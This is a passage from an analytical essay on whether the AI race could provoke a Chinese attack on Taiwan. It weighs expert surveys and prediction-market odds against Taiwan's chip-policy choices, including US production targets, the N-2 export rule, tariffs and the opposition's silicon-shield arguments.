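There are also reasons to doubt that AI would trigger a war over Taiwan. If Beijing expects the PLA and China's chip industry to keep improving, it does better by waiting. A war would also cut China off from the foreign chips it still gets, although this argument has been weaker since Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in November. And a political event such as a declaration of independence could push Beijing into war even if the state of the AI race gave it strong reasons to wait.

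The disagreement partly reflects what each group studies. People who write about AI tend to start from the value of superintelligence and ask what a losing country would do. China specialists start from party politics, Taiwanese elections and the PLA's readiness. They can better judge *T* and *C* in the earlier model, the value of Taiwan and the cost of war, while the AI forecasters know more about *d*, the effect of an attack on the race. Neither group has good evidence about *b*, how far China's leaders believe that AI will be decisive.

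### What the surveys asked

CSIS polled 64 experts between 10 August and 8 September 2022, just after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei. The experts were 28 former senior US officials, 23 former government analysts, and 13 academics and think-tank researchers. CSIS asked them how long Beijing would wait for unification, whether and when it would use force, and how it viewed American intervention. The poll closed a month before the first big US controls on AI chips, so probably few of the experts had AI in mind.

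CSIS and a Taiwanese defence institute published another survey, of 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts, in January 2024. Axios' *China is unable to invade Taiwan, most U.S. and Taiwanese experts say* (2024) reports that 26% of the Americans and 17% of the Taiwanese thought China could carry out an effective amphibious invasion, though most thought it could blockade the island. Lin, Hart and colleagues, who ran the survey, found that the experts thought a quarantine or blockade was more likely than an invasion in the next five years.

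The experts also predicted how Beijing would respond in 2024 if it disliked the result of Taiwan's presidential election. According to the Taipei Times (2024), three in five of the American experts expected a large exercise encircling the island. Among the Taiwanese experts, 43% expected such an exercise and 49% expected severe pressure without military force. China did hold a large exercise around Taiwan within days of Lai's inauguration that May.

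CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* sought to learn under what conditions Beijing would act against Taiwan. The full report has sections on Taiwan's election, the PLA's 2027 deadline and a Chinese economic slowdown, but none on AI, although by the time of the survey ChatGPT was a year old and Washington had tightened its chip controls twice. The experts' silence about AI is weak evidence of their views on it, because CSIS gave them no obvious place to express them.

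In a later CSIS survey, reported by Taiwan News, 71% of experts said the recent purges in the PLA would not deter Beijing from using force. This is compatible with the US officials' view that the purges have delayed China's preparations, since Beijing could be just as willing to use force but need more time to prepare.

All these panels are small. Even if the 52 Americans had been a random sample, a result of 26% would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 16% to 40%. They were invited, and people who accept may differ from those who don't. When Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, asked 162 experts how likely an invasion was within five years, only 51 replied.

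### What forecasters expect

Betting odds on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 fell by about a third between July 2025 and July 2026, but most of the fall may only reflect the shorter time left. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cited a figure of about 22% from Manifold, where people bet play money. Traders on Manifold's *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?* put the chance at 20% in July 2025. In late July 2026, the odds were 13% on Polymarket, where people bet real money, according to the price tracker Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*.

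The 20% forecast had about 29 months to run, which implies a risk of roughly 0.75% a month. At that rate, it would have fallen to 12% by late July 2026, with 17 months left. Polymarket's 13% therefore suggests that its traders thought an invasion in any given month was about as likely as the earlier forecast implied. If traders still think so, the figure in early December should be about 10%. The comparison is rough because the two sites have different rules and users.

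The post cited a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030. Traders on Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* put the chance at 32% and 35% on two dates in spring 2026. That market settles according to the result of a question on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts. An invasion counts only if China deploys at least 1,000 military personnel to take Taiwan's main island, so a blockade or the capture of Kinmen would not qualify. Manifold's 2027 question counts an attack intended as an invasion but excludes a limited conflict.

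The Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) covers several deadlines. In November 2025, after 886 people had taken part, the forecast for an invasion before 2028 was 10%. Metaculus had shown 20% earlier that year, and the passing of time alone can't explain so large a fall.

Metaculus forecasters thought a full-scale blockade was considerably more likely, though only 90 people had answered that question. They gave China a 13% chance of controlling at least half of Taiwan before 2030. Manifold forecasters put the chance of an invasion at about a third. Together, these figures suggest that forecasters think an invasion would be more likely to fail than succeed.

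The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives a much lower estimate. In November 2025 its forecasters saw a 1% chance that the PLA would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months, and the PLA did none of these. Manifold's figure for 2027 implied a chance of more than 4% for an invasion alone over a similar length of time. The two forecasts may disagree less than they seem to, because an invasion would need months of visible preparation. Forecasters who see none can safely give a low figure for the next six months and a higher one for later years.

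| Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | End of 2027 | 20% | July 2025 | Manifold |
| Invasion | End of 2027 | 10% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| Invasion | End of 2027 | 13% | July 2026 | Polymarket, via Orrery |
| Invasion | End of 2029 | 32–35% | Spring 2026 | Manifold |
| Full-scale blockade | End of 2029 | 40% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
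| Full-scale blockade | End of 2034 | 70% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan | End of 2029 | 13% | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | May 2026 | 1% | November 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative |

Individual predictions have a poor record. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* collects several. Robert O'Brien, the former national security adviser, said in 2021 that China could invade within two years, and said the same in 2023. Admiral Mike Gilday said in 2022 that the window for an invasion could open that year or the next. Neither man was strictly wrong, because each said only that an invasion could happen. The scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro made a stronger claim in 2022, predicting a "100% chance" that China would use some kind of force within five years, or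 by 2027.

### Whether war would come before AGI

The LessWrong post that cited Manifold argues that Xi may well escalate over Taiwan before he, or his successor, pays serious attention to AI. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a war is each year and how soon AGI arrives. The market prices from 2026 imply an invasion risk of roughly 10% a year, while the RAND forecasts implied about 2% a year, even counting blockades. If the risk stays constant from the start of 2027, the chance that a war comes before AGI is as follows.

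| AGI arrives at the end of | War first, at 10% a year | War first, at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 19% | 4% |
| 2031 | 41% | 10% |
| 2036 | 65% | 18% |

If the higher rate is right, anyone who expects AGI in the 2030s should treat a war as a central part of the forecast, as the post recommends. Leaving war out is a smaller mistake if the lower rate is right or AGI arrives by 2028. The figures also overstate the chance of a war unrelated to the AI race, because traders are betting on an invasion for any reason, including that race.

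The post acknowledges that if the years of greatest danger over Taiwan overlap with the last years before AGI, news about AI could change Beijing's plans for a war it already had in mind.

### Why the odds do not identify a cause

None of these forecasts is conditional on AI progress, so none can show whether AI would cause a war. If the chance of an invasion before 2030 is 33%, traders would pay the same price whether Beijing's older motives account for all of that risk or for only 20 percentage points, with the AI race adding the other 13.

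Two conditional forecasts would be more useful, one giving the chance of an invasion if the American lead in AI grows and the other if it does not. If AI has no effect, both should be 33%. If AI adds 13 points on average, and the lead is as likely to grow as not, the forecasts might be 46% and 20%.

Even a large gap between the two answers would not prove that AI was the cause. In Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, 19 forecasters gave a 10% chance of an invasion if China renounces force and 41% if it does not. The statement itself is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a government willing to make it would probably already be less inclined to invade. Similarly, a growing American lead in AI would probably come with tighter chip controls and worse relations, either of which could raise the risk of war. A better pair of questions would compare cases in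 which American policy was the same and only the lead differed.

Only one market in this group links a Taiwan war to AI, and it concerns how a war would affect AI development, not how an AI race would affect the risk of war. On Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, traders gave an 18% chance that a war would bring AGI closer, which means they expected the loss of chips to outweigh any boost from military research. Only about 15 people had traded on the question, and all bets are cancelled if there is no war.

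## How Taiwan's government and analysts respond

Lai Ching-te, Taiwan's president, tells foreign audiences that AI depends on Taiwan, which gives them a reason to keep the peace in the strait. American officials conclude from this dependence that the United States must make more of its own chips, while the hawks in *AI 2027* conclude that China should cut off the supply. Lai's message therefore also strengthens the case for moving the fabs and, possibly, for attacking them.

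### Lai's case to other countries

Lai called Taiwan indispensable to global AI development when he opened Computex, a Taipei technology trade show, in June 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan indispensable to global AI development*, 2026). He also said that preserving the status quo was the best way to protect technology supply chains (Hallam, *Taiwan's Lai*, 2026). In October he predicted that the world would rely on Taiwan even more as demand for AI grew (Focus Taiwan, *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities*, 2026).

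Customers might worry about relying so heavily on one supplier, particularly after China restricted its rare earth exports. In a speech covered by Taipei Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026), Lai answered that Taiwan's chip industry rests on democracy and the rule of law, and that the island keeps its promises to supply the world. François Wu, a deputy foreign minister, said Taiwan uses technology to connect with the world, not to control it, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026).

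But Lai does not want Taiwan's protection to depend on chips. He argued in a February 2026 interview with AFP, described by Domino Theory, that American support came before the silicon shield, citing the 1979 Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States sells the island defensive weapons. Another deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, told Foreign Policy that he was not "a true believer in the silicon shield". In his view, Taiwan's location, values and democracy made it important before semiconductors did, and chips have only added to that.

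The US Navy was protecting Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, which supports their argument. The argument is also convenient for Taiwan, because if American protection depended on TSMC's factories there, every new fab in Arizona would weaken that protection. Chen was also objecting to foreigners who see a society of 23 million people mainly as a source of chips.

Lai told AFP that if China took Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines would be next. He was describing an expansionist government that would want the island with or without an AI race. This is only modest evidence about Beijing's motives, because Lai needs support from both countries and has good reason to tell them they are in danger too.

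### How much production Washington wants

American officials have set several targets for moving chip production, and the percentages measure different things.

| Date | American target | What the percentage measures | Taiwan's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 50% (Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick) | Chips used in the United States | Taiwan never agreed to this and will not |
| January 2026 | 40% (Lutnick) | Taiwan's chip supply chain | "Impossible" |
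| July 2026 | 50% (President Trump) | World chipmaking capacity | The United States cannot build as many plants as Taiwan |

The first two targets may be more similar than they look. If American companies bought three-quarters of Taiwan's advanced chips, for example, making half of those chips in the United States would move about 38% of the island's advanced chip production. Trump's target is much more ambitious because it covers global capacity, and experts cited in Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026) consider it impossible.

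Lutnick presented the 50–50 split as good for Taiwan. According to Focus Taiwan's *KMT lawmakers slam U.S. '50-50' chip idea after Lutnick comments* (2025), he argued that the United States needs plenty of its own chips to protect the island, but he did not explain why. He may have meant that a country short of chips would struggle to fight a long war.

Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's trade negotiators, rejected the idea three days later. She said that it had come from Washington and that the two sides had not discussed it in that round of talks, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025). In February 2026 she also called the 40% target impossible. She argued that Taiwan has nearly 90% of advanced production because of an ecosystem of suppliers, engineers and science parks that took decades to develop, and that no government can simply move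 it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible': Vice premier* (2026). She said Taiwanese companies could build more in the United States, but only in addition to what they had at home.

In July, Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin responded to Trump by saying that TSMC was building or planning 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and that the United States would never reach that number however much it built, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). Two weeks later, TSMC raised its American plan from eight plants to 12, narrowing the gap with Taiwan.

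Kung's ministry then pointed out that TSMC already runs 19 such plants in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, had announced 13 more. If TSMC built everything it has announced, it would have 32 plants in Taiwan and 12 in the United States, or 27% of the combined total in the United States. Plants differ greatly in size, so the US share of capacity could be much higher or lower than that, though it would probably still be below Lutnick's 40%.

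The more of its AI chips the United States makes at home, the less China could gain in the AI race by attacking Taiwan. Suppose that Taipei had accepted the 40% target, and that finished plants in the United States, including packaging plants, supplied American AI companies with 40% of their new chips. In the earlier worked example, an attack would then cut off 60% of the new American supply instead of 80%. After two years, the American lead in computing power would be 3.6 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1. Cheng's refusal kept more of the industry in Taiwan but left China with more to gain from an attack meant to slow American AI.

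### The trade deal and the tariffs that followed

In January 2026 the United States agreed to lower its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, the same rate as for Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In return, Taiwanese technology companies would invest $250 billion there according to their own plans, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. Cheng called the investment an extension of Taiwan's industry and "not an industrial relocation", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). Premier Cho Jung-tai, who heads the cabinet, said the negotiators had hit a home run (Asia Business Daily's *Taiwanese Premier*).

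Twelve days after the deal, the two governments signed a statement on Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the AI supply chain. Taiwan endorsed the effort's principles but is not a signatory to Pax Silica itself, according to the Stimson Center. American officials say these agreements "hardwire" Taiwan's industry into the American economy, giving Washington more reason to protect the island. Domino Theory doubts this, because that reason could weaken as production moves off the island.

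Even after the deal, the US Trade Representative imposed a 10% tariff on certain Taiwanese products in July. Cheng said the rate was not final and would depend on a separate investigation into whether Taiwan's factories had too much capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

Washington was also preparing tariffs on chips. Cheng wanted the two sides to agree on tariff-free quotas for companies that invest in America, and a list of exemptions, before the tariffs took effect. Until that was settled, she said of the tariffs, "the later the better" (CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)). Lutnick said around the start of September that the tariffs were coming for companies that did not make chips in the United States. In November Trump again complained that Taiwan had taken the chip business and threatened tariffs of up to 200% in two years,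 according to SETN's *台股失守3萬7！川普喊200%關稅點名台灣偷晶片 台積電德州建廠時間曝*. He also said TSMC was planning a plant in Texas and was investing in America to avoid tariffs.

A Lowy Institute article warned that Washington could use Taiwan's dominance in chips as leverage against it, and this has since largely happened. Taiwan's importance to AI has brought it American investment and attention, but has also made it a target for tariffs from the United States, the country most likely to defend it.

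### Keeping the newest process at home

Taiwan lets its chipmakers build abroad but tries to keep them from exporting their newest technology. Faa-Jeng Lin, a deputy science minister, told legislators in December 2025 that the government follows an "N-2" rule, under which companies may take abroad only technology at least two generations behind Taiwan's most advanced. As TVBS News reported, he said TSMC could export its 1.6-nanometre process only if it had developed a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometre process at home.

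The policy has changed several times. Taiwan used to require that chips made abroad be one or two generations behind those made at home. Kung's predecessor, J.W. Kuo, then said that TSMC should decide whether to make 2-nanometre chips in America, according to The Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S*. In 2025 the legislature tightened the law on investment abroad. Yih's *The Case Against the Proposed Chip Security Act in Taiwan* (2026) explains that more investments now need advance approval, and that officials must consider national security and can order a company to sell an investment it has already made. A separate, stricter law covers investment in China.

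Even with a rule, officials have to decide what counts as a generation. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* notes that TSMC expected to have two leading processes at once from late 2026, one for ordinary devices and one for power-hungry chips such as those in data centres. Lin's example is also ambiguous, because a 1.4-nanometre process might be only one generation ahead of a 1.6-nanometre one.

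The N-2 rule will face a harder test in Arizona. According to SETN's *魏哲家宣布再砸3兆！台積電在美國總投資衝破8兆 A14製程與它全導入*, TSMC's enlarged site there will eventually run processes from the 4-nanometre class to A14, TSMC's name for its 1.4-nanometre generation. Before TSMC could run A14 in Arizona, the rule would require it to have a process about two generations newer in Taiwan. If customers or tariffs pushed TSMC to move faster than that, Taiwan's government would have to choose between its rule and its relations with Washington.

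The rule protects Taiwan's technical lead better than its share of the AI chip supply. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a process two generations behind TSMC's newest in Taiwan, so TSMC can already make Blackwell dies in Arizona without breaking the rule. American AI companies could in principle get most of their chips from US plants while the newest process stayed in Taiwan. Those chips would use more electricity and perform worse than chips made on the newest process, but the companies would no longer lose most of their supply if China closed the strait.

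### The opposition's charge of a sell-out

Taiwan's two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP), accuse the government of giving away the island's best protection. When TSMC announced a $100 billion expansion in Arizona in March 2025, the KMT's chief whip, Fu Kun-chi, asked what would happen to Taiwan's security if the company became "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company" (Michigan Public (2025)). Premier Cho replied that the government could not tell private companies how to operate but would review large investments, according to Taiwan News.

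The KMT legislator Hsu Yu-chen called Lutnick's 50–50 proposal exploitation and plunder. She argued that Taiwan's concentrated and irreplaceable output gives other countries a reason to keep the peace, and that Taiwan would lose its bargaining power if TSMC divided its most advanced production. Cheng Li-wun, then running to lead the KMT, said Washington should not treat Taiwan as a cash cow (TVBS News' *KMT head hopeful warns against U.S. trade pressure* (2025)).

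The trade deal drew similar complaints. The Taipei Times quotes KMT legislator Lin Pei-hsiang calling it "a substantial hollowing out of our country". Ko Wen-je, a former TPP chairman, said the government was selling Taiwan out to the United States. The TPP also objected that taxpayers could lose money on the credit guarantees if the investments failed or American policy changed.

Some of this is ordinary party politics, but the security concern is reasonable, and Seth Moulton shares it. China's Taiwan Affairs Office also accuses the United States of "economic plundering" of Taiwan, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *The Democratic Progressive Party authorities’ catering to the United States’ economic plundering*. The similar wording doesn't make the KMT's argument wrong. Hsu wants to keep the fabs because she thinks they deter an attack, while Beijing wants Taiwanese voters to distrust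 both their government and the United States.

Defenders of the government reply that the industry at home is thriving. Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial American embassy in Taipei, noted that Taiwan's chip output had grown from about NT$4.3 trillion in 2023 to a projected NT$8.4 trillion in 2026, an increase of 95%. This growth is a good answer to the claim that Taiwan is losing its chip industry, but a weaker answer to Hsu's argument. Her silicon shield depends on how easily others could replace Taiwan's chips, so it could weaken even while the island's output doubled.

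The most favourable account of Taiwan's role in AI came from two Americans, Chris Miller and David Feith, at a June 2026 forum hosted by a Taiwanese think tank, the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET). *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) quotes only these two speakers. Miller said that anyone who thought Taiwan was being hollowed out had not visited its chipmaking cities in a long time. Feith dismissed rumours that America would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months, and was more worried that Taiwan spent too little on defence. Domino Theory reports that TSMC's revenue in 2024 was 5.4 times Taiwan's defence budget.

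Public opinion seems closer to the opposition on this question. Domino Theory cites polls in which a majority of Taiwanese thought that moving production abroad weakens the silicon shield, and more than 80% thought TSMC was investing in America because of American pressure. These figures are only a rough guide, because the article doesn't include the poll questions or sample sizes. Respondents could also think that moving fabs weakens the shield without believing that the shield would stop China. Still, many voters apparently take the idea of a silicon shield seriously, even though Lai and Chen play it down.

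The KMT plans to propose a bill that would limit the size of overseas fabs and forbid exports of advanced chip technology without the legislature's approval (Wang and Shih, 2026, *KMT to propose legislative oversight for advanced chip technology exports*). The KMT and TPP control the legislature, so under the bill they could block a plant that the cabinet had already promised Washington. By August the KMT had not published the bill's text.

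Yih's main objection is constitutional. In Taiwan the legislature makes general rules and the executive applies them to individual cases. If legislators refused a company's investment, the company might not know which court to turn to. Yih also thinks a legislature, which debates in public and bargains between parties, is badly suited to judging trade secrets in an industry that changes within months. Legislators could get much of what they want by writing stricter criteria for officials to apply. Kung worries instead that the law could drive advanced research out of Taiwan and so weaken the shield it is meant to protect, according to a post carried by AI Gossip (2026).

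### Replies to talk of destroying TSMC

Taiwanese officials have rejected American talk of destroying TSMC's fabs. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that there was no need to destroy them, because captured fabs could not make advanced chips without foreign parts and equipment. Defence minister Chiu Kuo-cheng, responding to Moulton in May 2023, said more bluntly that his forces would not tolerate the fabs' destruction.

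Chen's reply is persuasive if China wants to use the fabs itself, but not if it only wants to deny their chips to American companies. Few people were thinking about that second motive at the time.

Chiu's reply raises the question of who would decide to destroy the chip plants. The plan in *Broken Nest* depends on Taiwan making the threat, and Beijing has little reason to believe it when Taiwan's defence minister publicly rejects the idea. Washington could still bomb the plants without Taiwan's consent, but it would then be attacking the people it had come to help.

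### The attacks Taiwan already faces

Taiwan's importance in chips already makes it a target for spies. *Taiwan in the Hidden War* (Chen and Swanström, eds., 2026), a collection with several Taiwanese contributors, describes a long Chinese campaign to get technology through investment, recruitment of engineers, academic exchanges and theft. Taiwan has prosecuted 159 people for spying for China since 2020, though many such cases concern military secrets rather than chips.

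This campaign fits the earlier argument that a country behind in technology has less risky options than war. It also gives China a reason to let Taiwan's companies keep operating, because spies and recruiters can learn much less from an industry that has shut down.

AI has also made cyberattacks easier. An editorial in the Taipei Times describes a 2026 hacking campaign in which AI agents launched 12 waves of attacks on Taiwan's government in four days. Dream Security, the Israeli company that detected the campaign, found that the operators wrote to one another in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.6 million Chinese cyber intrusions a day in 2025, 6% more than the year before. The editorial calls for better digital defences but doesn't mention chips or a race to superintelligence.

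Domino Theory suggests that hackers could disrupt TSMC's production without the political consequences of a military attack. In August 2018, a computer virus stopped production at several TSMC fabs for up to three days. TSMC said the virus had come in with new equipment. A deliberate attack could do more damage, but TSMC would presumably repair its systems within weeks or months. In the earlier calculations, even a complete cutoff did little to slow American AI within four months, so hackers would have to keep breaking in to slow it by much.

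### The decisions that scenarios leave out

In race scenarios, Taiwan makes almost no decisions of its own. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese forces move around the island and Chinese officials debate whether to attack it, but Taiwan's government does nothing. In one possibility raised on LessWrong, the United States ends a blockade by giving China access to TSMC's technology, even though TSMC is a Taiwanese company. Yitz's story is a partial exception, because TSMC's engineers decide the outcome by wrecking their factory.

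One way Taiwan's government could change these scenarios is by limiting the chips that reach China. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported in June that Taipei was considering its own limits on such sales. Exporting AI chips to China without permission was not then a crime in Taiwan, and its leaders were uneasy about restricting the industry that had given it the world's fifth-largest stock market. Six Taiwanese companies make more than 90% of the world's AI servers, according to Domino Theory, and smuggled chips may provide about a third of China's computing power. A strictly enforced Taiwanese law could therefore slow Chinese AI noticeably. It would also make Taiwan an active participant in the race and give Beijing a new grievance against it.

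Taipei also influences how soon the United States can do without Taiwan's chips. If the government enforced the N-2 rule strictly, or if the KMT's bill passed, American companies would depend on the island for longer, and the hawks' argument for an attack would remain strong into the 2030s. That argument would weaken sooner if Taipei let TSMC move production abroad faster.

In a crisis, Taiwan's leaders would have to decide whether to submit to Chinese inspections, how to divide scarce electricity between the fabs and everyone else, and whether to accept terms. They could also provoke or avoid a political crisis that Beijing's law treats as grounds for using force. Lai's emphasis on the status quo suggests he intends to avoid one.

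Some Taiwanese think their country has less freedom than this implies. Huang Chien-hao, a KMT legislator, said the government should reduce the danger of being on the front line instead of imagining itself as a chess player. Tien Wu, the chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, told the September trade show that expanding abroad was right politically, and added, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."
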